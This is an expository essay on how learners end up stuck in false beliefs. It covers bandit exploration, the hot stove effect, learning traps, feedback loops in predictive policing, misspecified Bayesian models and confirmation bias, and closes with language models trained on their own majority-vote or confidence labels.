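Here $t$ is the number of trials so far and $n$ is the number of times the learner has tried the option. After one failed trial of A and 1,000 trials of B, A's total would be about 3.7 and B's about 0.62, so a learner using UCB1 would have gone back to A long before this point.

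The logarithm in UCB1's bonus matters because it keeps the bonus of a neglected option rising. Banihashem and colleagues studied customers who are only moderately optimistic, whose bonus for a product depends on how many reviews it has but doesn't grow with time. Once these customers stop buying a product, its reviews and bonus stop changing, so they have no reason to try it again. More optimism makes failure less likely, but at any fixed level some chance of failure remains. Pessimistic customers fail about as often as those who go by the plain average. A small minority of strong optimists helps a lot, however, because everyone can read their reviews.

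Thompson sampling makes choices more random when the learner is more uncertain. The learner keeps a probability distribution for each option's success rate, draws one value at random from each distribution, and takes the option with the highest draw. If it starts by treating all success rates as equally likely, one failure still leaves a 25% probability that A's rate is above 50%. Even after 1,000 trials of B, it would choose A about a quarter of the time. It chooses A more often as results from A come in.

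According to *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026), the best algorithms have a regret of about $\log T$ divided by the gap between the two options, where $T$ is the number of trials. Going from a thousand trials to a million therefore only doubles the regret. That is a small loss for a learner that runs for a long time and can tolerate a few bad results.

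Exploration often burdens people who don't benefit from it. A customer who receives an untested product for the sake of later customers may reasonably object, and a platform can't force anyone to buy it. The 2026 paper examines whether people might explore enough for their own purposes. In its model, each person can see everyone's earlier results and makes several choices in a row, like someone who tries a few ways of getting an AI system to write a CV. If results never varied and only the best attempt counted, the first person with two attempts would try both options and show everyone which was better. But if results vary and each attempt takes even a little effort, the group can still settle on the worse option, however many attempts each person has, as long as the number is fixed. When an option looks bad on a long record, a few attempts aren't enough to make retesting it worthwhile.

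Even a learner that weighs these costs perfectly may end up with the wrong option. Michael Rothschild's *A Two-Armed Bandit Theory of Market Pricing* (1974) shows this with a shop that doesn't know how customers will respond to different prices. The shop values profit today more than profit later, and it follows the best possible plan given that preference, including experiments. With some probability, it still ends up charging the less profitable price forever.

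An invented example shows why it can be sensible to stop testing alternatives. A familiar option succeeds 50% of the time. An unfamiliar one has a 10% chance of having a 60% success rate and a 90% chance of having a 30% success rate. Fifty trials of the unfamiliar option would usually show which rate is correct, but would lose $0.9 \times 0.2 \times 50 = 9$ successes on average. If the learner has only 200 trials left, the expected gain is $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 200 = 2$ successes, so it should keep using the familiar option. If it has 10,000 left, the expected gain is 100, so it should run the test. A learner that skips the test will be wrong one time in ten, but it has an estimate of that risk, which a greedy learner does not keep.

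### Hot stoves and dangerous bees

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, used the same mechanism to explain why people and organisations often avoid risk and resist change. They showed that ordinary learning from success is biased against options that look worse at first than they are, so it can produce behaviour that is usually attributed to cautious characters or cultures. They called this the hot stove effect. The name comes from the image of a cat that has been on a hot stove and won't jump on a cold one either (repeated in Fujikawa, *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*).

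Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* explains that the bias arises because people stop choosing an option they underrate, so they don't discover their mistake as they would if they overrated it and kept choosing it. The paper extends the argument to people who choose the option less often without giving it up entirely.

A simple game shows how strong the effect can be. A safe option always pays nothing, and a risky one wins or loses a pound with equal probability, so neither is better on average. The players don't dislike risk, and they keep taking the risky option until their average result from it falls below zero. Half of them stop after one round, and about 92% have stopped after 100 rounds. Almost everyone ends up thinking that the risky option loses money, and their own results support this.

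*Hot Stove Effect*, an overview, reports that Erev and colleagues use the effect to explain why people take fewer risks as they gain experience, since the chance of having had a bad experience rises with time. It also cites a study by Dittmar and Duchin (2016), which found that company managers who had worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks later borrowed and invested less. This fits the hot stove effect but doesn't prove it, because those managers may also have learned something true about debt.

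Denrell and March found that the bias weakens when learners adapt more slowly, act less precisely or remember less reliably, because they are then more likely to return to an option that once went badly. However, such learners also stay longer with options that really are bad.

A learner can also form a false belief about a whole class of things from one bad experience. Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, call a stable false belief that survives extensive experience a learning trap, and they produced one in the laboratory. Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2024), in *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?*, later used the same task with cartoon bees. Each bee has four features with two possible values each, such as spots or stripes, so there are 16 different bees. A bee is dangerous only if it has a particular combination of two features, such as spots and antennae.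 A player who approaches a bee gains one point if it is friendly and loses five if it is dangerous. Avoiding a bee earns nothing, and the player doesn't find out whether it was dangerous.

Four of the 16 bees are dangerous. A player who avoids every spotted bee will never get stung, but will also miss four friendly bees and earn only 8 of the 12 points available in each round. This rule is what Slivkins and his co-authors call a decoy. Its predictions are correct for every bee that a player following it approaches, but following it earns fewer points than following the true rule would. Testing it also looks unattractive, because half of the spotted bees are dangerous and approaching one at random loses two points on average.

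In the original experiments by Rich and Gureckis, about 20% of the participants who got feedback only when they approached a bee learned the full rule. About 45% settled on a rule with one feature and were typically convinced that they had mastered the task. Most participants who saw what each bee was whether or not they approached it learned the full rule, so the limited feedback, not just the difficulty of the rule, kept the others from learning it. Selective attention also contributed, because people who had noticed one useful feature tended to ignore the rest.

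More practice didn't free people from the trap, so Budiono and her co-authors tested whether seeing other people's choices would. Players first learned alone, then continued while watching a partner's choices but not the partner's results. In the first experiment, the partners were real people. Only seven trapped players happened to get a partner who knew the full rule, and one of them escaped. Seven players are too few to support a conclusion. In the next two experiments, a computer program played the partner. The table shows how many trapped players went on to learn the full rule.

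| Partner | Player saw only the partner's choices | Player also read the partner's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Used the full rule | A third of 25 | 80% of 25 |
| Used a different one-feature rule | Under 10% of 24 | Over 30% of 32 |
| None | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 |

A trapped player and a partner with a different one-feature rule each have, in principle, the evidence to correct the other. A partner who avoids all bees with antennae will still approach spotted bees without them, which is what a player who avoids spots needs to see. Yet most trapped players learned nothing useful from this partner, and more than 15% of those who read the partner's rule replaced their own false rule with it.

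Budiono and colleagues suggest that such a partner may look incompetent, because he avoids half of the bees that the player knows to be friendly. If so, a player's false belief affects both which bees she approaches and whose example she thinks worth following.

Children may be less prone to such traps. In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, Liquin and Gopnik (2022) gave children and adults a similar task. Preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than the adults and learned the true structure better.

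### A loop in police patrols

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to decide where to send patrols. Some of those records come from residents' reports, but others come from crimes that officers discover on patrol, which they can only do where the software has sent them. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modelled this feedback mathematically. They focused on PredPol, a program that police in Los Angeles and other American cities used at the time. Kristian Lum and William Isaac had already simulated its use for drug crime in Oakland and found that it repeatedly sent officers back to the same neighbourhoods.

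The model is an urn of red and black balls, each standing for a recorded crime in one of two neighbourhoods. Each day, someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and sends the only officer to the neighbourhood that colour represents. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. A neighbourhood with more recorded crime therefore gets more visits, which lead to more recorded crime.

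If the two neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the share of patrols each receives eventually settles at a level unrelated to crime. When the model starts with one ball of each colour, every split from 0% to 100% is equally likely. If the rates differ even slightly, the neighbourhood with the higher rate eventually gets all of the patrols. With a 10% chance of finding a crime on each visit to one neighbourhood and an 11% chance in the other, all patrols end up in the second. The goal was to match patrols to crime, which would have meant a split of about 48 to 52.

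Unlike the greedy learner, this one chooses at random, so for a long time it keeps visiting both neighbourhoods and could detect that their rates are nearly equal. Dividing the crimes found by the number of visits would give roughly 10% and 11%. It goes wrong because it uses the raw count of crimes, which mostly reflects how often it has visited each neighbourhood.

Ensign and her co-authors also ran the model with figures for the two areas of Oakland with the most recorded incidents, which started with 609 and 379 balls. Based on estimated drug use, the first area should get 56.7% of the patrols, but in the simulation its share went to 100%. Including residents' reports helps because they don't depend on patrols. If reports and discoveries count equally and both reflect the true crime rates, the researchers' formula puts the first area's share at about 60%, which is much closer but still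 too high.

The correction discards some of the discovered crimes, and more of them where patrols are more frequent. If 90% of patrols go to one neighbourhood, the software discards 90% of the crimes that officers discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. Survey statisticians do something similar when they give less weight to groups they have sampled more heavily. With this filter, the urn came close to the right shares in simulations. The filter also worked on PredPol without any change to the program. In 300 simulated runs of a year each, the uncorrected program's allocations varied wildly from run to run. With the filter, they were still noisy but stayed around the right level.

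The correction works only if patrols keep visiting both neighbourhoods, since no weighting can make up for a place officers never go to. It also assumes that officers are equally good at finding crime everywhere. If they search harder in one neighbourhood, they will record more crime per visit there, and adjusting for the number of visits won't remove the difference. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail if recorded crime doesn't track actual crime, and cite considerable evidence that crime reporting is skewed by area and type of crime. Their results come from simulations, so they show how such a loop can arise, but not how much it affected patrols in any real city.

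## Reading the data through a fixed assumption

The patrol software had records from both neighbourhoods but misread them. Many learners similarly have plenty of data but reach the wrong conclusion because they interpret all of it through an assumption they never test.

### The least bad hypothesis

A model is misspecified if it is a set of hypotheses that does not contain the truth. Suppose that a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a learner is sure that it is either fair or lands heads 80% of the time. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that the coin is fair by

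$$\left(\frac{0.5}{0.8}\right)^{60} \times \left(\frac{0.5}{0.2}\right)^{40} \approx 4{,}700$$

A learner who started with even odds is now 99.98% sure that the coin is fair, which it isn't.

The statistician Robert Berk proved the general result in 1966. Beliefs concentrate on the available hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the process that produces the data, as Fudenberg and Lanzani summarise it in *Which misspecifications persist?* (2020). Here the divergence from the true coin is about 0.020 for "fair" and 0.105 for "80% heads". The odds in favour of "fair" grow at a rate set by the difference between the two, about 9% with each toss.

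The learner has moved closer to the truth, since 50% is a better guess than 80%. But its certainty only reflects how the two hypotheses compare, and would have grown in the same way if both had been terrible. To find out whether the better one is any good, the learner has to calculate how often a fair coin would produce such results, a step that Bayes' rule doesn't include. A fair coin gives 60 or more heads in 100 tosses about 3% of the time, and 600 or more in 1,000 less than once in a billion attempts.

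### When actions shape the data

Berk's theorem covers data that arrive whatever the learner does. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, extended the idea to learners whose actions affect what they see. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, the learner's actions are the best ones given its beliefs, and its beliefs are the best available fit to the data that those actions produce. Esponda and Pouzo proved that if the learner's behaviour settles down at all, it settles at such a point. (With several players, the same has to hold for each of them.)

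One of their examples is an instructor who ignores regression to the mean, in which an unusually good or bad performance tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. Each student performs twice, and the instructor praises or criticises the first attempt. Both scores are pure luck, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and her comments have no effect. But she believes that the second performance will be like the first, apart from the effect of her comment. If she criticises everything below average and praises everything above it, the students she criticised improve by 0.8 points on average and those she praised get worse by 0.8. She concludes that criticism works and praise does harm.

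So she begins to criticise good performances too, restrained only by the harm that insincere comments do to her reputation. If that harm equals two points for every point by which a performance was above average, she ends up criticising every performance below 0.88, or about 81% of them. Her evidence changes because she now criticises many students who did well. The criticised students improve by only 0.33 on average, while the few she still praises did so well that they fall back by 1.43. The difference of 1.76 is just enough to justify criticising everyone up to 0.88, so she carries on.

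The greedy learner in the bandit problem got stuck because it stopped trying the alternative, but a learner with a misspecified model can stay wrong even while it keeps trying every option. Esponda and Pouzo describe a seller who can charge 2 or 10. He would sell 34 units on average at the low price and 2 at the high one, so the low price brings in 68 and the high price 20. He assumes that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, with an intercept between 33 and 40 and a slope between 3 and 3.5. The line that fits both prices has an intercept of 42 and a slope of 4, both outside the ranges he considers.

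If the seller always charges 2, the line that best fits his sales is 40 minus 3 times the price. It predicts that he would sell 10 units at a price of 10 and take in 100, so he tries charging 10. If he always charges 10, every line that fits his sales predicts that he would take in more at 2, so he goes back. In equilibrium, he charges 2 in 35 periods out of 36 and believes that both prices earn the same. He keeps collecting data on both prices, but his forecasts for both remain wrong.

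Sometimes a wrong model does no harm. In another of their examples, a worker pays a progressive tax but doesn't realise that the rate rises with income. If he thinks he will pay his average rate on the next pound he earns, he works too much, because the true rate on that pound is higher. If he instead fits a straight line to his past tax bills, its slope matches the true rate around his income, so he works exactly the right amount even though he is wrong about the rates that richer and poorer people pay.

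### An overconfident learner

In *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018) modeled a person who is too sure of his own ability and has to learn about something else. The model includes random noise, and the person applies Bayes' rule to everything he has seen. The following example is simplified and uses invented numbers.

A manager works with a colleague. Her ability is $a$, his is $b$, and $e$ is the amount of responsibility she gives him. Their output is

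$$a + b - 0.5\,|e - b|$$

The last term is the loss from giving him too much or too little responsibility, so she should set $e$ equal to $b$. The true values are $a = 5$ and $b = 10$, but the manager is certain that $a$ is 7. She starts with the correct estimate of $b$, 10, and after each round changes it to whatever value explains the latest output.

In the first round she sets $e$ at 10 and expects an output of 17, but gets 15. Since she won't question her own ability, she solves $7 + b - 0.5(10 - b) = 15$ and concludes that $b$ is 8.67. She gives him less responsibility, which lowers output, and she blames him for that too.

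| Round | Responsibility given ($e$) | Output she expects | Actual output | Her new estimate of $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 17 | 15 | 8.67 |
| 2 | 8.67 | 15.67 | 14.33 | 7.78 |
| 3 | 7.78 | 14.78 | 13.89 | 7.19 |
| In the long run | 6 | 13 | 13 | 6 |

Each round moves her estimate of her colleague a third of the remaining way to 6, where it settles. She then expects $7 + 6 = 13$, and the real output is $5 + 10 - 2 = 13$. Her forecasts, which were two points out at the start, are now exactly right, so if she judged her progress by their accuracy, she would think she had learned a great deal. But her estimate of her colleague was exactly right at the start and is now four points too low, and the team's output has fallen by two.

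If she had been unable to change $e$, she would have stopped at 8.67 and output would have stayed at 15. Acting on what she learned made both her beliefs and her results worse, which is why Heidhues and colleagues call this kind of learning self-defeating. They also prove that the more it matters to choose the right action, the further from it the learner ends up. If the loss in the example were 0.8 per point instead of 0.5, she would end up rating her colleague at 0, and output would fall to 7. She might also leave for another job. If she were offered one worth 14, she would turn it down at first because she expects 17 from this one, but she would accept it later because she then expects 13, even though the team could produce 15.

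Underestimating herself would have reduced output much less. If she were sure that $a$ was 3, the first output would be better than she expected, and she would raise her estimate of $b$ to 14. Giving her colleague that much responsibility would lower output to 13 and bring her estimate back down to 11.33. It would stay there, with an output of 14.33. The drop to 13 would correct her high opinion of her colleague, whereas the losses caused by overrating herself confirm her low opinion of him.

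Her overconfidence would do no lasting harm if output depended only on her action and the total of their two abilities. She would still underrate her colleague, but by exactly as much as she overrated herself, so she would get the total right and choose the right action. Heidhues and colleagues point out that this is odd, because statisticians usually consider it an obstacle to learning when two causes can't be told apart in the data.

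In *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, Götte and Kozakiewicz (2022) tested the theory on 171 people, mostly students, in a laboratory in Bonn. The participants took an IQ test and estimated how well they had done compared with others. Then, in each of several rounds, they had four attempts to guess a hidden whole number between −10 and 10. After each guess they saw a score that depended on the guess, the hidden number and their relative performance in the IQ test. They also had tables showing which combinations of number and performance would explain the score. In a control condition, the score didn't depend on the guess.

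Overconfident participants drifted further from the hidden number as they received more feedback, and the most overconfident drifted furthest. The difference from the control condition was significant, which suggests that the loop between guesses and scores was responsible. But the effect was smaller than the theory predicts, because some people changed their minds about themselves. The share with an unbiased view of their own performance rose from 7.6% before the task to 25% after it, though almost 80% of those who began overconfident remained so. In a later session, 155 people did the same task with a stranger's IQ result in place of their own. Overconfident participants were more willing to lower their opinion in this version, and they drifted less. People evidently find some assumptions harder to question than others, but the theory treats the assumption about ability as completely fixed.

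### What the early records would show

The manager in the illustration could have caught her mistake by checking her final view against the earlier results. If she is a 7 and her colleague a 6, the first two rounds should have produced 11 and 11.67, but they produced 15 and 14.33. Those two results were enough to rule out an ability of 7, because at that ability one requires $b$ to be 8.67 and the other requires it to be 7.78. She missed this because she fitted each result by itself and then forgot it.

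Real results are noisy, so two wouldn't settle the matter. Even a learner who keeps all the records has a problem, because the revealing ones come early and thousands of unremarkable ones follow. Heidhues and colleagues give their learner a demanding test. With unlimited data, he uses his final belief to work out the noise in each past result, then compares the distribution of that noise with the one he expected. He passes because he has taken nearly the same action almost all the time, and his final belief correctly predicts that action's results. He would fail if something made him keep taking two different actions, since his belief could not correctly predict the results of both.

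What the manager learns depends on which other action she tries. If she reduces $e$ from 6 to 5, she expects 12.5 and gets 12.5. If she raises it to 7, she again expects 12.5 but gets 13.5. A manager who thinks she still trusts her colleague too much will naturally test the lower value, and the result will reassure her. Even the higher value will help only if she is willing to reconsider her own ability. Otherwise, she will look for a compromise value of $b$ that is a little wrong about both.

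### When a rival model takes over

People sometimes abandon a model that fits badly. Ba (2021), in *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts*, asks which wrong models a learner would keep even if it could switch to another. Her learner uses one model at a time to interpret results and choose actions, and compares it with a rival. After each result, the learner calculates the Bayes factor, which is the likelihood ratio in favour of the rival, and switches if this ratio exceeds a fixed threshold.

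Suppose the manager allows for normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, and every result happens to equal its true average. Her rival model is the true one, with $a = 5$ and $b = 10$. A result is $e^{d^2/2}$ times less probable under a model that misses it by $d$ than under one that predicts it exactly (here $e$ is the mathematical constant). Her forecasts miss by 2, 1.33, 0.89 and so on. The Bayes factor in favour of the true model is therefore 7.4 after one round, 18 after two and 27 after three, but it never gets past 37. With a threshold of 20 she switches in the third round, and with a threshold of 50 she never does. Once she has settled at 6, both models predict 13, so further results can't favour either.

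Suppose she had started with a low opinion of her colleague, at 7 instead of 10. Her first forecast misses by only half a point, and the Bayes factor never exceeds 1.25. Her initial error about her colleague keeps her from discovering that her belief about herself is false, because she never makes the run of bad forecasts that would have revealed it.

Ba proves a general version of this. A wrong model can survive against every possible rival, including the truth, only if it has a self-confirming equilibrium, in which it perfectly predicts the results of the learner's own actions. The learner must also have some chance of staying at that equilibrium and must start with beliefs concentrated near it. If those beliefs are more spread out, at least one possible rival is certain to displace the model. In a later version of the paper, *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, she adds that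 a simple wrong model with entrenched beliefs can be harder to displace than a complex correct one.

The instructor's model doesn't meet the first condition. It implies that, among the students she criticised, those who did better the first time should also do better the second time, and they don't. A rival model that allows for regression to the mean would fit better with every new student and would eventually pass any threshold, but she has to think of it first. A learner who considers only small changes, such as a seller who tries different straight lines but never a curve, can keep a wrong model that a very different one would have replaced.

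If a learner considers an unlimited number of rivals, one of them will fit the noise in the data by luck, and Ba shows that the learner may then abandon even the true model. A higher threshold remedies this but also makes a false model harder to displace.

In Fudenberg and Lanzani's account, models spread when they lead to better actions, rather than when they fit the data better. Each generation learns from data that the previous one produced, and a few people adopt a broader model. If it leads them to a better action, their numbers grow. Even if they do no better, their unusual actions may produce data from which the majority learns of a better option. However, a model that fits better can lead to worse actions. For example, if a cook's oven runs ten degrees cool and the temperature in his recipe is ten degrees too high, the errors cancel, and correcting only one of them makes his bread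 worse.

A group of people who share a false model can keep it indefinitely if it correctly predicts the results of the actions they take. According to Fudenberg and Lanzani, this is especially likely in a closed group of similar people. People with different tastes choose different actions even when they share a model, so their combined records cover more possibilities.

### Checking how beliefs move

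The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin devised a test that needs only a record of someone's beliefs over time, with no rival model. It relies on the same averaging that kept Roxanne's confidence in her gauge at 50%. People who update correctly can't predict which way their beliefs will move next.

Let $p_t$ be the probability that a person gives to some claim at time $t$. The movement from one time to the next is the squared change in $p$, and the person's uncertainty is $p(1-p)$, which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Since the expected value of the next belief is the current one,

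$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p_{t+1} - p_t)^2\big] = p_t(1-p_t) - \mathbb{E}\big[p_{t+1}(1-p_{t+1})\big]$$

On average, then, beliefs should move exactly as much as uncertainty falls.

The reader who counted one report twice first moves from 50% to 75%. This is a movement of 0.0625, and uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.25 to 0.1875. After the second step, to 90%, total movement is 0.085 but uncertainty has fallen by 0.16. This reader has moved too little for the gain in certainty, because the second step always goes in the same direction as the first. Someone who goes from 50% to 80%, then to 30% and then to 70% has moved too much, with a total movement of 0.50 and a fall in uncertainty of only 0.04.

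The equation holds only on average, so one person's record on one question proves little, and the test needs many such records. The test can also miss errors. A reader who jumps from 50% to 90% after one report passes, because the movement and the fall in uncertainty are both 0.16. The overreaction shows up only if the truth later comes out. When the report was false, the reader then drops from 90% to 0%, which happens often enough to raise the average movement to 0.37, while uncertainty falls by 0.25.

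The test doesn't help with a belief that never moves. The manager was certain of her own ability at the start and at the end, so both movement and the fall in uncertainty are zero, and she passes. Her opinion of her colleague, however, fell in every round. If many managers had the same experience, they could tell that their revisions were predictable, but they still wouldn't know which assumption was responsible.

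### Learning more from good news than from bad

A learner can also misread data by giving some results more weight than others. Psychologists often describe learning from rewards with a simple rule. The learner has an estimate $Q$ of what an option is worth, receives a reward $r$, and moves the estimate part of the way towards it. The fraction is called the learning rate. With separate rates for good and bad surprises, the rule is

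$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha^{+}(r - Q) \ \text{ if } r > Q, \qquad Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha^{-}(r - Q) \ \text{ if } r < Q$$

Suppose that an option pays +1 or −1 equally often, so that it is worth nothing on average. The learner's rate is 0.3 for good surprises and 0.1 for bad ones. The estimate stops drifting when the upward and downward steps balance:

$$0.3\,(1 - Q) = 0.1\,(1 + Q)$$

This gives $Q = 0.5$. The estimate keeps fluctuating around that value however long the learner continues, and the learner would prefer this worthless gamble to a certain payment of 0.3. This bias makes people overrate a risky option they keep choosing, whereas the hot stove effect made them underrate risky options.

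Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues (2017), in *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, tested whether people learn more from good news in general or from news that supports their own choices. Participants repeatedly chose between two options with uncertain rewards. In the first experiment, 20 people saw only the result of the option they chose. They learned more from good surprises than from bad ones, which fits both explanations. In the second, another 20 people also saw what the other option would have paid. They again learned more from good surprises about the option they had chosen, but they learned more from bad surprises about the option they had turned down. In both cases, they learned more from results that suggested they had chosen well.

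The researchers then compared several versions of the learning rule. The one that described the second group best had only two learning rates, one for results that supported the choice and a lower one for results that went against it. A tendency to repeat earlier choices might produce similar behaviour, but a version with that tendency built in fitted worse. The bias towards supporting results appeared whether the options were equally good, one was better, or the better option changed halfway through. People with a stronger bias also developed a stronger preference between two options that each paid off half the time. These are small experiments, and the learning rates are estimates from a fitted model, not observed directly.

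Most people in the bee experiments who saw every bee's true nature avoided the trap, but seeing every result may not be enough to overcome this kind of bias. Suppose again that option A succeeds 60% of the time and option B 50%, and that a success is worth +1 and a failure −1. A learner has settled on B but sees the results of both. Its learning rate is 0.3 for results that support its choice and 0.1 for those that don't. On average, it will value B at +0.5 and A at −0.33, although their true average values are 0 and +0.2. A long run of failures from B could still make it switch to A, but typical results won't.

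### Pain that people expect to feel

The bias can be even stronger when expectations also change the experience. Yazdanpanah, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Social information creates self-fulfilling prophecies in judgments of pain*, recruited 111 people for three tasks. Participants rated the pain of having a forearm heated to 48, 49 or 50°C, the pain of people in videos, and the effort of mentally rotating objects. Before each trial they saw ten dots, which they believed were the ratings of ten earlier participants. In fact, the dots clustered high or low at random, regardless of what came next. Participants said how much pain or effort they expected, went through the trial, and rated it.

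High dots raised the ratings in all three tasks, even when the heat, video or rotation was the same. People had up to 72 trials of each task over three days to discover that the dots meant nothing. The dots' effect on ratings shrank a little but was still substantial at the end.

Yazdanpanah and colleagues identify two causes. First, expectation affected the pain people felt, accounting for about 21% of it in their best-fitting model, with the heat accounting for the rest. Second, people learned more when a surprise was in the direction the dots had suggested. After high dots, they adjusted their expectations more if the pain was worse than expected, and after low dots, more if it was milder.

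The first cause can't sustain a false expectation by itself. If someone expects too much pain, the expectation makes the pain feel somewhat worse, but still less bad than expected. The surprise is about a fifth smaller than it should be, so the person corrects the expectation more slowly but does eventually correct it. Unequal learning can leave a lasting error. If a learner has a rate of 0.3 for surprises that agree with the dots and 0.1 for those that don't, and the three temperatures are equally likely, its expectation would settle roughly 0.4°C above the true average after high dots and roughly 0.4°C below it after low dots. The expectation then alters how the heat feels, and the learner uses that altered feeling as evidence for its next update.

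Participants reported their own ratings and weren't paid to be accurate, so some may have gone along with the dots to be agreeable. The researchers think this can't be the main explanation, partly because earlier studies with similar cues found changes in the body's involuntary responses. The pattern also didn't hold for everyone, since some participants in the video and effort tasks seemed not to learn from the trials and simply followed the dots.

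### When a biased learner chooses better

Learners often choose better when they weigh good and bad news unequally. In *Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents*, Bergerot, Barfuss and Romanczuk (2024) simulated groups of up to 20 learners choosing between two options, each of which gave a reward of +1 or −1. Each learner could see the others' choices and rewards. Unbiased learners used a learning rate of 0.1 for all results, while biased learners used 0.15 for results that supported their choice and 0.05 for the rest. The biased learners collected more reward in most conditions. The exceptions were single learners when the options succeeded 60% and 40% of the time, and groups of fewer than four when the options succeeded 90% and 70% of the time.

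These learners choose partly at random, but the larger the gap between their estimates of the two options, the more reliably they pick the one they rate higher. A bias that exaggerates the gap therefore makes up for their random choices. For a single learner that sees only its own results and keeps trying both options, the balance equation gives the following gaps.

| Success rates of the two options | Gap with equal rates | Gap with rates of 0.15 and 0.05 |
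|---|---|---|
| 30% and 10% | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 90% and 70% | 0.40 | 0.18 |

Giving successes extra weight makes the better option stand out when successes are rare, but when they are common, it pushes both estimates close together near the top of the scale, making the options harder to tell apart. This matches the conditions in which single learners gained or lost from the bias. In a group, each learner also sees the results of the option it rejected and lowers its estimate of that option, which widens the gap between the estimates again.

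The biased learner often earns more than the unbiased learner, even though its estimates of what the options are worth are less accurate. Whether the bias is an improvement therefore depends on whether the goal is to earn rewards or to estimate the options' worth accurately. An unbiased learner might get much of the same benefit, without distorting its estimates, by choosing less randomly once it has enough data.

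The benefit also depends on the bias being moderate. In longer simulations with the 90% and 70% options, learners whose two rates differed by a factor of three did better than unbiased ones in groups of at least about two. When the rates differed by a factor of nine, the group had to have at least four to six members. Bergerot and colleagues found that beyond a certain strength of bias, some learners became firmly attached to the better option and others to the worse one. Small groups could divide into two camps even though all their members had seen the same results.

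## Learning from labels the learner made itself

A label is the answer attached to a training example, and a self-generated label is one that the model derives from its own outputs. If the model is wrong about something, the labels it trains on may be wrong about it too.

The practice is older than today's language models. Because labelled examples are expensive and unlabelled ones are nearly free, researchers have often trained a model on a few labelled examples, used it to predict labels for many more, and then trained it on its most confident predictions, which they call pseudo-labels.

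Suppose a program sorts photographs of cats and dogs, and in its measurements each animal forms a dense cluster. With only four labelled photographs, its dividing line may clip the edge of the dog cluster. Most dogs are still well inside the right side, so the program labels them correctly, and training on them pushes the line into the gap between the clusters. But if the first line runs through the middle of the dogs, the program will confidently label some dogs as cats and learn from that. Eric Arazo and colleagues put the psychologists' name for this danger into the title of a 2020 paper, *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*. (Semi-supervised learning combines labelled and unlabelled examples.)

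When language models generate their own training signal, they mostly use majority votes or confidence, the two rewards described at the start. Both rely on the assumption that an answer is more likely to be right if the model gives it often or with high probability. This is frequently true. In *RESTRAIN*, Yu, Su and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 answers per problem from Qwen3-4B-Base and found that large majorities were right much more often than small ones. However, on many problems the majority answer was wrong even though a correct answer was among the 64.

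### What a model can gain from its own answers

Self-training can improve a model, which is surprising because the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that a model can't create information about the world by processing its own outputs. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain the gains as a matter of computation, since the model may already contain the information in a form that is hard to extract.

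Suppose a model writes a solution one step at a time, starting with algebra 60% of the time and with a diagram 40% of the time. After algebra, no single continuation has more than a 20% chance, so no complete algebraic solution has a probability above 12%. After a diagram, one continuation has a 90% chance, so that complete solution has a probability of 36%. If the model always takes the most likely next step, it will start with algebra and miss the most probable solution. Real solutions have thousands of steps, so searching for the most probable one can be infeasible, but calculating the probability of a given solution is easy.

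Huang and colleagues call the remedy sharpening. Let $r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x)$ be a score that the starting model gives to response $y$ on question $x$, such as the logarithm of its probability. A sharpened model $\hat\pi$ gives the response with the highest score:

$$\hat\pi(x) \approx \arg\max_y \; r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x)$$

They tested this without training by drawing 50 responses to each question and keeping the most probable one. Across seven models and six tasks, this method often did better than choosing the most likely next token at each step. On mathematics problems, Phi3.5-Mini assigned noticeably higher probabilities to its correct solutions than to its incorrect ones.

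Sharpening can count as refinement, even though it adds no information. If a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and various wrong answers the rest of the time, concentrating on its most frequent answer raises its accuracy from 40% to almost 100%. But if it gives one wrong answer 40% of the time and the right one 30%, sharpening lowers its accuracy from 30% to almost zero. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees in advance that a model's own score will track quality, and the case for sharpening rests on experiments in which the score did.

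### The same push for right and wrong answers

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what one round of majority-vote training does to a single problem. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the majority and 0 if it doesn't. Training maximises the expected reward minus a penalty, which is a constant $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the policy at the start of the round. The best policy under this trade-off multiplies the probability of every rewarded response by $e^{1/\beta}$ and then rescales, so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the majority answer starts with a share $p$, its new share is

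$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

With $1/\beta = 1$, a share of 0.40 rises to 0.64 after one full update, 0.83 after two and 0.93 after three. The formula does not depend on whether the answer is correct.

Each update multiplies the majority answer's odds by $e$ (about 2.7), much as each rereading of the same report tripled the odds for the reader who counted it as new evidence.

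He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's share goes to 1 under two assumptions. The first is that the majority answer never changes. This is reasonable with enough samples per vote, because the leading answer's share only grows. It is less safe with few samples. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, the less common answer wins a majority of eight samples about 17% of the time.

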